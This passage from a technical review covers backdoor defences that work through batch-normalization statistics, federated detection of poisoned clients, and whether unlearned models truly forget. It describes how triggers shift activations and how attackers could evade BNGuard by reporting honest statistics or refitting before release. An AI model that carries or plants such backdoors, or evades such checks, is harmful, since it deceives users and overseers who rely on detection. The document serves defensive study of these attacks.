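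The closest case to delayed release comes from machine unlearning. Kalani and colleagues, as described by Shen and Li, trained models with nine unlearning methods and then refitted only the statistics. Accuracy on the supposedly forgotten data changed by up to 78 points, which they attribute to the running statistics rather than the weights. If so, the weights still had an ability that the statistics were hiding. However, nobody had planned this, and the ability was ordinary recognition, not a response to a trigger.

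A large change in behaviour after a refit doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) describes an object detector with no fault whose stored statistics didn't match its activations because its normalization layers were frozen. Refitting the statistics on images from use reduced the detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, from 0.38 to about 0.12. This was probably because the rest of the network had adjusted to the frozen values during training, so they worked as constants even though they were no longer accurate averages. Anyone testing for delayed release would therefore need to apply the same refit to a second model with the same training history but no backdoor, and compare the changes.

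## Can the statistics reveal or remove a backdoor?

Changing the normalization statistics can disable a backdoor, but methods that target the trigger's effect on the statistics must first find the trigger. Re-estimating the statistics on clean images would be much easier, but there is little reason to expect it to work. In federated learning, the statistics can also reveal an attack if the attackers report them honestly.

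### How a trigger shifts the activations

In a backdoored network, a trigger shifts the activations in much the same direction whatever image it appears in. *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same CIFAR-10 images with and without a trigger. The trigger clearly changed the distribution of activations late in a backdoored ResNet-18, but made almost no difference in a network without the backdoor.

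They then asked whether undoing this shift would give the pictures their true labels back. Suppose the trigger raises a channel's activations by s on average and leaves their spread unchanged. Raising the stored mean by s as well cancels the effect:

(h + s) − (μ + s) = h − μ

If the trigger also multiplies the standard deviation by r, the stored variance must be multiplied by r² (the published formula has r, apparently by mistake) and the mean needs a further adjustment. For a simple two-class network with normally distributed inputs, Li and colleagues prove that more triggered pictures get their true label as the stored statistics get closer to those of the triggered pictures. The proof assumes that the classifier and the attack each succeed more than half the time, and that the trigger doesn't increase the standard deviation.

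### Correcting the shift

The defender needs full access to the model and a small set of labelled clean pictures, but not the training data. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 1,000 pictures. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the trigger. For every pair of classes, an existing detector searches for the smallest change that makes the model give pictures of one class the label of the other. If an unusually small change is enough, the detector reports a backdoor and its target label.
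2. Add the estimated trigger to the clean pictures, run them through the network with and without it, and record how each channel's activations are distributed.
3. Adjust each channel's stored mean and standard deviation by gradient descent until the two distributions match as closely as possible.
4. Keep both versions of the network. The original classifies every picture first. If it outputs the suspected target label, the corrected version classifies the picture too, and its answer counts if the two disagree.

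The filters, the output layer and the affine parameters stay fixed. In a ResNet-18 the method changes fewer than 10,000 numbers. The new values come from gradient descent and no longer describe the average of any data, so the method isn't a refit.

The fourth step is necessary because the corrected network subtracts the trigger's shift from every picture, including clean ones that never had it.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered pictures given their true label, after |
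|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 95.7% | 1.4% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, faint chessboard | 96.9% | 1.3% | 91.4% | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one altered pixel | 89.1% | 1.0% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, slight warping | 91.5% | 0.4% | 90.3% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger only on target-class training pictures | 93.0% | 5.9% | 90.6% | 89.7% | 80.6% |
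| CIFAR-10, blended cartoon | 97.3% | 12.8% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wave pattern | 99.9% | 1.6% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-100, small patch | 90.4% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100, faint chessboard | 91.7% | 5.2% | 69.2% | 68.6% | 58.8% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs), small patch | 100% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 93.1% |
| TinyImageNet, small patch | 80.6% | 0.4% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 49.7% |
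| ImageNette, small patch | 91.4% | 0.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| VGGFace2 (faces), small patch | 97.7% | 0.5% | 89.9% | 89.2% | 88.9% |

The last column matters because a model can still mislabel triggered pictures when the attack success rate is low. With the wave pattern, the correction almost stopped the attack, but the model still mislabelled two-thirds of the triggered pictures.

The fourth step does much to preserve clean accuracy, because it leaves most clean pictures to the original network. Across six kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points when the attack had one target label. When the attack moved every class to the next one, so that every label was a target, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.9 points.

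Much of the protection also seems to come from knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an older method, retrains the whole network on correctly labelled pictures that carry an estimated trigger. In tests by Li and colleagues, it reduced attack success on the same six triggers to between 0.6% and 3.4%, with clean accuracy of 87–89%. Clean accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher with the correction, and part of that gap may come from using the corrected network so rarely. The correction's advantage was clearer when clean data were scarce. With 10 clean pictures per class, the patch attack still succeeded 25% of the time with Neural Cleanse, compared with 1.9% with the correction.

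Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor designed to keep triggered activations close to clean ones, and the correction reduced its success rate from 99.8% to 0.7%. A backdoor designed to evade the trigger detector would be a harder test, since the correction can't start until the detector finds a trigger.

### Would a refit on clean pictures do the same?

Refitting the statistics on clean pictures gives a mean and variance that suit clean inputs. Those pictures don't contain the trigger, so they provide no information about the shift that the refit would need to cancel.

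It could even make the trigger's effect stronger. Suppose a channel's activations on clean pictures have mean 0 and variance 1, and the trigger adds 5. If a tenth of the training pictures carried the trigger, the shipped statistics already include part of its shift. The table shows the layer's output for typical clean and triggered activations of 0 and 5 (with γ = 1 and β = 0, and ignoring ε).

| Pictures behind the statistics | Mean | Variance | Clean activation becomes | Triggered activation becomes |
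|---|---|---|---|---|
| training data, 10% triggered | 0.5 | 3.25 | −0.28 | 2.50 |
| clean only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 |
| half triggered | 2.5 | 7.25 | −0.93 | 0.93 |
| triggered only | 5 | 1 | −5.00 | 0 |

The clean refit doubles the triggered activation, from 2.50 to 5.00. If only 1% of the training pictures were triggered, the activation would rise less, from 4.43 to 5.00. Statistics measured on triggered pictures cancel the shift, and Li and colleagues achieve roughly the same effect by gradient descent.

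A real network could behave differently, because a refit changes the inputs to every later layer and the trained parameters may depend on the old values. A clean refit might therefore break a fragile backdoor by accident.

*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest measurement. Its "BN-cleaning" method runs a few pictures per class through the network and updates only the running mean and variance. It needs no labels, but every picture carries a trigger that the defender has already extracted from an attacked input. On a traffic-sign classifier, the method cut the success rates of four attacks from 98–99.9% to 0–2.5%. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 99.7% for three of the attacks and fell from 99.3% to 93.0% for the fourth, which blended a second image into the whole picture.

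Clean accuracy survived even though the last row of the table pushes clean activations down to −5. If ReLU comes next, it turns both 0 and −5 into zero, so a channel that responds only to the trigger can be suppressed without affecting clean pictures. A blended image probably also shifts many channels that clean pictures need, which would explain the loss of 6 points.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that backdoors are hidden in the batch-normalization layers, but in their own experiments the attack succeeded every time on a VGG16 face classifier with no such layers. Changing the statistics can cancel a trigger's effect wherever in the network the filters that detect it are. They did not run the same procedure on the same pictures without the trigger as a control, and they leave to future work whether data other than triggered pictures could also work.

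### Replacing the layers or resetting the features

Kadir and colleagues tested their replacement layers, which use batch statistics and have no affine parameters, against several attacks. One attack changed both the model's answer and its heat map. On CIFAR-10, the replacement reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to between 1% and 10% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 10% to 71–85%. The heat maps also returned close to their original form in most tests. The defence did worst on traffic signs, where an attack that changed the answer but preserved a gradient-based heat map still succeeded 57% of the time.

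They report separate scores for triggered and clean pictures, so each test batch may have contained only one kind. If so, the statistics of the triggered batches would have cancelled the trigger's shift, as in the last row of the table. A deployed model would rarely receive a batch of only triggered pictures. With one triggered picture among 200, the triggered activation in the example would still be 4.69.

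Attack success was also low with batches of one, where the statistics come from a single picture. However, Kadir and colleagues recommend more than five pictures for the best results. Putting a few triggered pictures into large clean batches would show whether the defence works in ordinary use.

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026), a defence with a similar-sounding name, changes the features that feed the network's final layer and leaves the normalization layers alone. It uses 2,000 clean pictures to measure the mean of these features and how they vary together. It then flags any input whose features are unusually far from the mean, using a threshold that about 10% of clean pictures also exceed. It replaces the flagged input's features with the average for clean pictures outside the target class, so the defender must know the target class but not the trigger.

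Averaged over four triggers on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 99.5% to 7.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%. The warping trigger still succeeded 27.7% of the time and accounted for nearly all the remaining attack success. The method failed on two of eight network designs, where it flagged only 10% and 27% of triggered pictures.

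The reset gives every flagged picture the same features and therefore the same label, so it can block an attack but can't recover the correct label. It also fails against an attacker who prepares for it. Yu trained backdoors that keep triggered features near the centre of the clean ones, and these backdoors still succeeded 99.6% of the time after the defence was applied. The defence flagged 97% of the triggered pictures, so the supposedly neutral replacement features were themselves producing the target label.

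Yu also tried to remove the trigger from these last features with LEACE, which erases whatever a linear classifier could use to tell triggered pictures from clean ones, but attack success stayed at 99.2%. Li and colleagues may have succeeded because they also corrected earlier layers, before the network had lost the evidence for the true class.

### Which numbers each repair changes

| Method | Stored mean and variance | Affine parameters | Information about the attack |
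|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | adjusted by gradient descent | kept | estimated trigger |
| Zhou and colleagues, BN-cleaning | measured on triggered pictures | kept | extracted trigger |
| Zhou and colleagues, BN-unlearning | updated | retrained | extracted trigger |
| Kadir and colleagues | replaced by batch statistics | removed | none |
| Yu | kept | kept | target class |

None of these methods changes the filters. BN-unlearning, which also retrains the affine parameters on correctly labelled triggered pictures, reduced the success of all four attacks on the traffic-sign classifier to zero.

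Any repair made through the statistics could also be made through the affine parameters, but a repair through the statistics is easier to undo. If a model is repaired by BN-cleaning and its owner later refits the statistics on clean pictures, the stored mean in the example returns from 5 to 0, and the trigger works again. A repair made through the affine parameters would be more likely to survive, because refitting the statistics doesn't change them.

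Pruning would also survive a refit, but it switches a channel off for every picture. Li and colleagues tested adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons that raise the error most when disturbed. On the six CIFAR-10 triggers, it left attack success at 3–47% and clean accuracy at 82–86%. Pruning was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had no estimate of the trigger and fewer clean pictures than its designers had used.

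### Finding malicious clients by their statistics

In federated learning, the server can compare the running statistics that different clients send. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) uses this comparison to detect clients that train on unrelated pictures, such as handwritten digits, under a chosen label. The attackers keep their weights close to those of an honestly trained copy, which defeats most defences that compare weights, but their running statistics still shift.

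Their defence, BNGuard, takes the running means and variances from the first batch-normalization layer of each client's model. It computes the average and variance of the running means across channels, then does the same for the running variances, which gives four numbers per client. A standard clustering method divides the clients into two groups based on these numbers, and the server uses only the updates from the larger group. This assumes that most clients are honest.

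With 20 clients, four of them malicious, BNGuard made few mistakes. (Xu and colleagues use "false positive" for a malicious update that the server accepts, so the false alarms here are the honest updates it rejects.)

| Clients' data | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly divided | 0.75% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, unevenly divided | 1.25% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, unevenly divided | 2.5% | 1.2% |

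When clients had different mixtures of CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded 7–9% of the time with BNGuard and 84–100% of the time with two defences that compare weights. BNGuard did worst on MobileNetV2, where the server accepted 8.75% of malicious updates and the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time.

These false-alarm rates come from experiments that included an attack. The clustering method always divides clients into two groups, so it would reject some honest clients, such as a hospital with an unusual scanner, even with no attackers present. Testing BNGuard on honest clients alone would show how often this happens and how much it lowers accuracy.

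BNGuard also worked best by far with statistics from the first layer. With statistics from the last layer, the server accepted 55% of malicious updates and rejected 27% of honest ones. Early layers respond to basic colours and edges, which differ between digits and photographs. A small patch on an ordinary photograph would shift the first layer's averages far less, so BNGuard may detect unusual data better than it detects backdoors in general.

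Xu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know which defence the server uses. An attacker who knew could replace the running statistics with honest ones before sending the update. This would take almost no effort, because the attack already trains an honest copy of the model for comparison. It would probably not weaken the backdoor, because the attack doesn't depend on the attackers' own statistics. It still succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the server used no defence and averaged all the updates, four-fifths of which were honest.

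The server can't easily check the reported values, because that would require the client's private data. It could measure every model's statistics on its own clean pictures, but then the attacker's unusual pictures would no longer affect the averages directly.

Someone inspecting a single downloaded checkpoint has a similar problem, because a gap between the shipped statistics and a clean refit wouldn't prove that there was a backdoor. In the earlier example, the shipped mean would be 0.5 instead of 0 and the variance 3.25 instead of 1, but ordinary differences, such as cropping and flipping during training, also move these numbers. An attacker could also remove this evidence by refitting the statistics on clean pictures before releasing the model. In the example, that would make the channel respond more strongly to the trigger.

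## Do claims that a model has forgotten data survive a refit of its statistics?

Most claims that a model has forgotten data survive a refit, as long as the model worked properly beforehand. Two papers from September 2026 tested this by refitting the statistics of unlearned image classifiers without changing any weights. Kalani and colleagues found that a refit could change accuracy on the supposedly forgotten data by up to 78 percentage points. But when Shen and Li refitted models released by other researchers, most hardly changed.

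### What an unlearned model has to match

The direct way to check whether a model has forgotten its forget set is to compare it with a second model trained from scratch on the *retained set*, the training data that is kept. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes the retrained model as the widely accepted gold standard. Unlearning methods exist because retraining for every deletion request would take too much compute, but researchers can retrain a model for an experiment.

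Researchers usually test unlearning by comparing accuracy on the forget set, the retained set and new test pictures. The right score on the forget set depends on what it contains. If it is a whole class, a model retrained without the forget set has never seen that label and gets 0%. If it is a mix of pictures from many classes, the retrained model should do about as well on them as on any new picture. MU-Bench, a public collection of unlearned models, uses a rule that suits the second case. A model passes if its forget accuracy and test accuracy differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

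The retrained model's running statistics come only from retained data, while the unlearned model's depend on the unlearning procedure. Some procedures keep the original model's statistics, which were computed partly on the forget set. Others update the statistics while the weights are changing, sometimes on batches of forget-set pictures, which is how Jawandhia and colleagues ended up with a collapsed model. None of the releases that Shen and Li measured records which of these happened. They also searched 19 unlearning papers that compare batch-normalized networks with a retrained model, and only four mention the running statistics.

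A gap between the two models can come from the weights or from the statistics. Refitting both models' statistics on retained data rules out the statistics as the cause.

Kalani and colleagues did such refits in *The Batch-Norm Illusion*, on models they had trained themselves. According to Shen and Li, the paper proves that any change after a refit comes from the running statistics and not from the weights, and the effect disappeared in networks without normalization. The proof is sound but easy to misread as showing that the statistics contain the ability to classify the forgotten images, which means and variances alone can't do. If accuracy on the forget set rises after a refit, that ability was already in the weights, and the statistics shipped with the model were interfering with it.

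That could happen in two ways. The statistics might have been masking the model's memory of the forget set specifically, or they might have been damaging the model in general, so that it did badly on everything, including the forget set. The claim of forgetting would be false only in the first case.

### An audit of released models

Shen and Li worked with 263 checkpoints whose published accuracies they could reproduce to within 2 points. They ran a full set of refits on 221 of these. All 221 came from MU-Bench, used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and had passed MU-Bench's own rule.

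For each refit they drew 8,000 retained pictures and applied the random crops and flips used in the original training. They then computed the exact mean and variance one layer at a time, from first to last, so that every layer received activations already normalized with the new values. (PyTorch's `update_bn` instead runs the whole network in training mode, so its result depends on how the pictures are batched.) They confirmed with a checksum that the weights had not changed, and measured accuracy on pictures that were not used in the refit.

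They repeated this ten times per checkpoint, with a new sample of pictures and new random crops each time. A checkpoint counted as *displaced* only if all ten refits raised its accuracy by more than 1.2 points. They took that margin from the typical spread between MU-Bench models that differ only in random seed.

The ten refits form a sign test. If a checkpoint's typical shift were exactly at the 1.2-point margin, each refit would be equally likely to land above or below it, and all ten would land above with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Even if all 221 checkpoints sat exactly on the margin, chance would produce only about 0.2 false detections. The test also excludes a checkpoint with nine refits above the margin and one just below, so the totals are minimums.

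On forget accuracy, 47 of the 221 checkpoints were displaced, by a median of about 2.2 points. The count rises to 56 with a margin of 1.0 and falls to 31 with a margin of 1.5.

The refits also raised retained accuracy in 39 checkpoints and test accuracy in 40. If the old statistics had lowered accuracy only on the forget set, accuracy on other pictures should not have changed. Gains on the forget, retained and test sets suggest that the refit mostly repaired general damage.

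Checkpoints made by the same method could behave differently. Among the CIFAR-100 models, 12 of the 18 made by "bad teaching", in which the model imitates an incompetent teacher on the forget set, were displaced. NegGrad, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, had an average shift of less than 1 point. Shen and Li tested this shift and found it equivalent to zero within the margin, yet 8 of the 45 NegGrad checkpoints were displaced. The average for a method therefore can't show whether a particular model is affected, and finding out requires testing that model.

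### Half of the first result was an error

Shen and Li report that their first version of the refit was wrong. Correcting it cut the largest average shift for any method from 5.02 points to 2.47.

The fault seems to have been in how Shen and Li prepared the images. When they refitted a model from which nothing had been removed, its test accuracy fell by 2.55 points with the centred crops used in tests, but by only 0.08 points with the random crops used in training. Burns and Steinhardt had found the same problem when they refitted ordinary classifiers.

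Other choices mattered much less. Replacing the exact average with a running one changed the result by about 0.03 points, and two refits on entirely different sets of retained pictures differed by 0.18 points. But an error in one line of image preparation can change the result by as much as the effect under study, so a shift of 2 or 3 points means little unless the researchers say how they refitted the model.

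### Few verdicts change

A small shift matters most when a model is close to the pass mark. One bad-teaching checkpoint, with 2% of the data removed, passed with a gap of 4.1 points between its accuracy on the forget and test sets, but failed after the refit widened the gap to 5.7 points.

The refits changed 14 verdicts, some from pass to fail and some from fail to pass. Shen and Li then applied two checks. In the first, they used the accuracy printed in the release instead of recomputing it, and 12 of the changes remained. In the second, only four changes exceeded the "recalibration budget" of about 0.7 points, which is how far accuracy moves when someone refits a model that has forgotten nothing. Two changes passed both checks, and both held on all ten refits.

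Shen and Li present these two cases as proof that such cases exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. The ranking of methods also hardly changed. Of 32 pairwise comparisons, none reversed on forget accuracy and three reversed on test accuracy.

They also trained 45 unlearned CIFAR-100 models of their own, choosing the strength of unlearning to put the models' scores near the pass mark. The refit moved the scores of 20 models, one by 13 points, but none crossed the pass mark. The closest was 0.2 points short of crossing it.

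A second public release, Unlearning Comparator, includes the retrained models as well as the unlearned ones. Its unlearned models are CIFAR-10 classifiers from which an unlearning method has deleted one class. The table shows the average effect of a refit on the remaining nine classes.

| How the class was removed | Change in accuracy on the retained classes |
|---|---|
| retraining without it | +0.01 points |
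| CF-k | +0.05 |
| AdvNegGrad | +1.92 |
| SSD | +11.38 |

As expected, the refit barely changed the retrained models, since their original statistics had been measured on the same kind of data. The original and refitted statistics were almost identical, with the typical channel differing by 0.2% of its standard deviation. This serves as a check that the refit itself does no harm.

Three of the ten SSD checkpoints account for nearly all of that method's average gain, and one of them gained 58.6 points. All three had failed the release's own test before the refit. Shen and Li report that accuracy on the deleted class stayed at zero wherever the refit improved a model, so the refit did not restore that class in this release.

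### Stale statistics

If the model isn't recovering the forget set, something else must be changing the results. Shen and Li attribute the change to *stale* shipped statistics, which describe the network as it was before its weights changed.

Suppose a channel multiplies an input that averages 2 by a weight of 1. Its stored mean is 2, which the layer subtracts. Unlearning then raises the weight to 1.5, so the channel's true mean becomes 3. If the stored mean is still 2, the channel's value after subtraction is 1 too high for every picture, whether or not the picture belongs to the forget set. A refit sets the stored mean to 3 and removes the error.

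The rival explanation is that the shipped statistics still contain a trace of the forget set, which a refit on retained data removes. Shen and Li tested this on 20 checkpoints by changing only the pictures used for the refit. Most of the pictures were the same in every refit, and the rest were either other retained pictures or pictures from the forget set, included in their natural proportion or in full. Including forget-set pictures in their natural proportion changed forget accuracy by 0.015 points on average, and including all of them changed it by 0.057. The change was less than half a point for every checkpoint.

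The shipped statistics were much further from their refitted values in the ten checkpoints with the largest shifts than in the ten with the smallest. Adding removed pictures moved the statistics less than a fifth as far, and by the same amount in both groups. But the distances were tiny, about 0.5% of a standard deviation for the median channel, so either a minority of channels had moved much further or small errors accumulated over dozens of layers.

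MU-Bench's pass rule suggests that the forget set was a random sample of the training data. If so, the result of the picture-swapping test was fairly predictable. Random samples from the same source have nearly the same mean and variance, so swapping one for another can't change the normalization statistics much.

Deleting a whole class would be a harder test. In the toy network with cat, dog and truck channels, the global means are (1, 1, 1), and an average cat scores 2 for "cat" and −1 for each of the other labels. Refitting on dogs and trucks alone changes the means to (0, 1.5, 1.5). The cat then scores 3 for "cat" and −1.5 for the others, so its lead grows from 3 points to 4.5. Leaving a class out of the statistics can therefore make it stand out more, just as a clean refit can make a trigger stand out. The CF-k result is somewhat reassuring, because its models come with the original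 statistics, which include the deleted class, and refitting barely changed the models' published figure. But that figure is for the retained classes, where this effect should be weakest.

Shen and Li read the code for each method, without looking at the results, and noted whether it updated the running statistics on batches that included removed data. Methods that regularly did so shifted by 1.9 points on average, and methods that never did shifted by 0.03. They interpret this difference as an effect of the path the weights took during training, though it could seem to favour the rival explanation. Training on the forget set pushes the network in an unusual direction, so a running average collected along the way may not fit the final weights, whichever pictures went into it. The picture-swapping test supports this interpretation, because changing the pictures while keeping the final weights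 fixed had almost no effect.

### Twins with identical weights

Shen and Li's twins, which are pairs of networks with identical weights, provide the most direct evidence that stale statistics can do serious damage. One twin in each pair kept the original model's running statistics throughout the unlearning. Shen and Li trained the networks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

The gaps of 9.50 and 75.81 points in test accuracy between twins are averages over five random seeds for two of the unlearning procedures. The table shows the results behind these gaps and the results after Shen and Li refitted the statistics on retained data.

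| Procedure | Test accuracy, statistics updated | Test accuracy, statistics frozen | Forget accuracy gained by refit, updated | Forget accuracy gained by refit, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning on retained data | 95.7% | 86.2% | 0.0 points | 11.1 points |
| training on wrong labels for the forget set | 88.8% | 13.0% | 3.2 | 79.6 |
| gradient ascent on the forget set | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

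Fine-tuning used none of the removed pictures, but the network's frozen twin still lost 9.5 points, so the procedure can cause this damage without using the forget set. The relabelled networks lost far more, but their weights had also moved more than five times as far, so distance alone might explain the difference.

To separate the two, Shen and Li ran three procedures at six strengths with five seeds each, making 90 pairs of twins, and compared procedures whose weights had moved equally far. The gap between twins was still about 34 points larger for the procedure that used the forget set, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 46. Most of the frozen networks in this comparison were too damaged to use. In the one matched comparison where they all remained usable, both gaps were under 0.6 points, but the experiment could only detect differences of about 13 points. How far the weights moved doesn't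 fully explain the gap between twins, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from networks too damaged to use.

The SVHN experiment also exposed a weakness in the 5-point rule. All 40 of its networks passed, including 19 that were far less accurate than their retrained counterparts. In four of the five gradient-ascent runs, the weights had overflowed to NaN (not a number), and those networks still passed. A broken network does equally badly on removed and new pictures, so the gap between them is small.

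### Why both papers can be right

The refit raised forget accuracy by 79.6 points in the frozen relabelled networks, about the size of the largest change that Kalani and colleagues found. Shen and Li could reproduce an effect that large only in models that fail some basic requirement. Before the refit, those networks classified 13% of the test pictures correctly on a ten-class task. Their low forget accuracy was not evidence that they had forgotten particular data, because they had lost the ability to read digits.

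The two papers also report different quantities. Seventy-eight points is the largest change across nine methods, while 47 out of 221 is a count of modest changes among models that had already passed a test. Very large reversals are almost impossible among those models, because a MU-Bench model that passes has a forget accuracy within 5 points of its test accuracy. It can gain 78 points only if its accuracy was very low to begin with.

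Kalani and colleagues treat the refit as a way to expose false claims of forgetting. Shen and Li treat it as a repair for lost general accuracy, and stress that they recovered no removed content. Comparing forget accuracy with test accuracy before and after each refit would help to settle this disagreement. If both rise from 10% to 88%, the refit has repaired the model's general accuracy, but if forget accuracy rises from 0% to 78% while test accuracy stays at 90%, the model still held information about the forget set before the refit.

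Some of Shen and Li's results lie between these cases. In the 45 CIFAR-100 models trained to end up near the pass mark, the refit raised forget accuracy more than test accuracy, and the gap between the two widened in 33. A model that does better on removed pictures than on new ones probably still retains some information about the removed ones. In these models, the stale statistics may have hidden a little of that information as well as lowering accuracy in general.

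A comparison with the retrained models in the class-deletion release supports the same conclusion, though the effect is very small. For one of the four methods, the refit moved the model's behaviour about 1.7% of the way back towards the original model, and it did so for all ten deleted classes.

None of this contradicts the picture-swapping test, which showed that the forget set doesn't survive in the statistics. The test couldn't show whether the forget set survives in the weights, because every version had the same weights.

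### Knowledge that the final layer no longer reads

Gao and colleagues explain the surviving knowledge through the weights, without reference to the statistics. They divide a classifier into the layers that compute features and the final layer that turns features into scores. They argue that many unlearning methods mainly change how the final layer scores the features of the forgotten class, while the features still identify that class.

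In the toy network, changing one weight can make the model seem to have forgotten cats. An average cat has centred activations of (2, −1, −1), and the classifier reads the "cat" score from the first channel. If unlearning reverses the sign of that weight, the cat scores −2 for "cat" and −1 for the other labels, so the network never classifies it as a cat. An average dog, at (−1, 2, −1), now scores 1 for "cat" but still scores 2 for "dog", so it is still classified as a dog. Forget accuracy is zero and accuracy on the other classes is unchanged, but the first channel still distinguishes cats as well as before. Deleting the "cat" output would be even simpler and would also leave the features unchanged. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) likewise argues that output scores cannot prove forgetting.

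A refit wouldn't expose this kind of hiding. With the means for dogs and trucks alone, the cat's score for "cat" falls further, from −2 to −3. Gao and colleagues instead used a linear probe, training a new final layer on the network's existing features. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, where the unlearned networks' own accuracy was always below 6%.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
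|---|---|---|---|
| original | 94.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random-label | 92.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

The retrained model in the second row is the baseline, because a network that has never seen a cat still learns about fur, ears and legs from dogs and deer, and a probe given labelled pictures of cats can use those features. When a model scores 92.5% after unlearning, only the excess over the retrained model's score is evidence of leftover knowledge. That excess is about 15 points for Random-label and SalUn on CIFAR-10, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below the retrained model.

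The case is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where all four methods score 24 to 28 points above the retrained model. It is weakest when the forget set is a single CIFAR-100 class. There the probe scored 85.2% on the retrained network, which was never trained on that class, compared with 75.0% on the original and less than 85.2% on every unlearned network. These scores are weak evidence about forgetting, both because of that result and because a CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images.

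Gao and colleagues also ran the unlearning methods on the final layer alone. The networks' accuracies on the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained were about the same as when the methods could change every layer, so the usual scores can't distinguish a changed final layer from changed features. To make unlearning change the features, they propose fixing each class's final-layer weights to the average features of that class, so that the final layer can't change independently of the features.

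Stale statistics could produce some of the same symptoms in a batch-normalized network. If the last normalization layer subtracts the wrong mean, the features shift relative to the final layer, but a newly trained probe can adjust to the shift. The probe could then be accurate while the network's output was not, as if the final layer had stopped using the features. Stale statistics are unlikely to be the main cause of Gao and colleagues' results, because a wrong mean affects every picture and would rarely reduce accuracy to zero on only one class. Their Random-label network scored zero on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class but still had 92.9% accuracy on the retained ones. Refitting the statistics before training the probe would show how much they contribute.

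Fine-tuning experiments also give strong evidence that memory of removed data can survive. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) had image classifiers forget individual training pictures, and the models still got about half of those pictures right. Fine-tuning on retained pictures alone raised this to nearly 100%, while a model retrained without the removed pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. Because the retrained model didn't improve, the recovery can't have come from the retained pictures alone. Unlike a refit, fine-tuning changes the weights, but in training mode it also updates the running statistics. Refitting only the statistics on the same pictures would show how much of the recovery needs new weights.

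Unlearning can also leave knowledge hidden in models that don't use running statistics. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested unlearning methods on language models and found that most appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

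## Do language models have the same weakness?

Most language models don't have this weakness because they store no running statistics that someone could replace. Their normalization layers compute statistics for each token (a word or piece of a word) separately and then discard them. The results for classifiers therefore don't carry over, as Shen and Li point out about their own audit. Other parts of a language-model service can still make an answer depend on other users' requests or on numbers fitted from data, but they work differently from batch normalization.

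### Normalizing one token at a time

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed taking the mean and variance over all the activations in a layer for a single input, instead of over a batch. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, represent each token as a list of d activations, h₁ to h_d. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write out the calculation for one token (ignoring ε):

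yᵢ = γᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ

μ = (h₁ + … + h_d)/d

σ² = ((h₁ − μ)² + … + (h_d − μ)²)/d

*RMS normalization* leaves out the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling did most of the work, so they divided by the root mean square and subtracted nothing:

yᵢ = γᵢhᵢ/r

r² = (h₁² + … + h_d²)/d

The models they tested performed about as well as with layer normalization and ran in 7% to 64% less time.

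A token with activations (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so layer normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0 gives (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). Its root mean square is about 3.54, so RMS normalization with γ = 1 gives (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). Both methods compute their statistics from only the token's four activations.

Ba and colleagues avoided stored averages because they wanted to normalize recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Batch normalization would need separate averages for every step, and it would have none for the last steps of a sequence longer than any in the training data. Layer normalization does the same calculation in training and in use, so it doesn't need a separate evaluation mode.

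In the earlier toy network, an average cat produces activations of (3, 0, 0). Layer normalization would subtract their mean, 1, from each channel, whatever other images were in the batch. Like the layers in the group-normalized classifiers, it stores no averages that someone could replace with the averages for cats.

The gains γ and shifts β can still change what the model does, but they are ordinary trained weights, so a check for altered weights covers them and a refit can't release a hidden behaviour through them.

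### Where batch normalization remains

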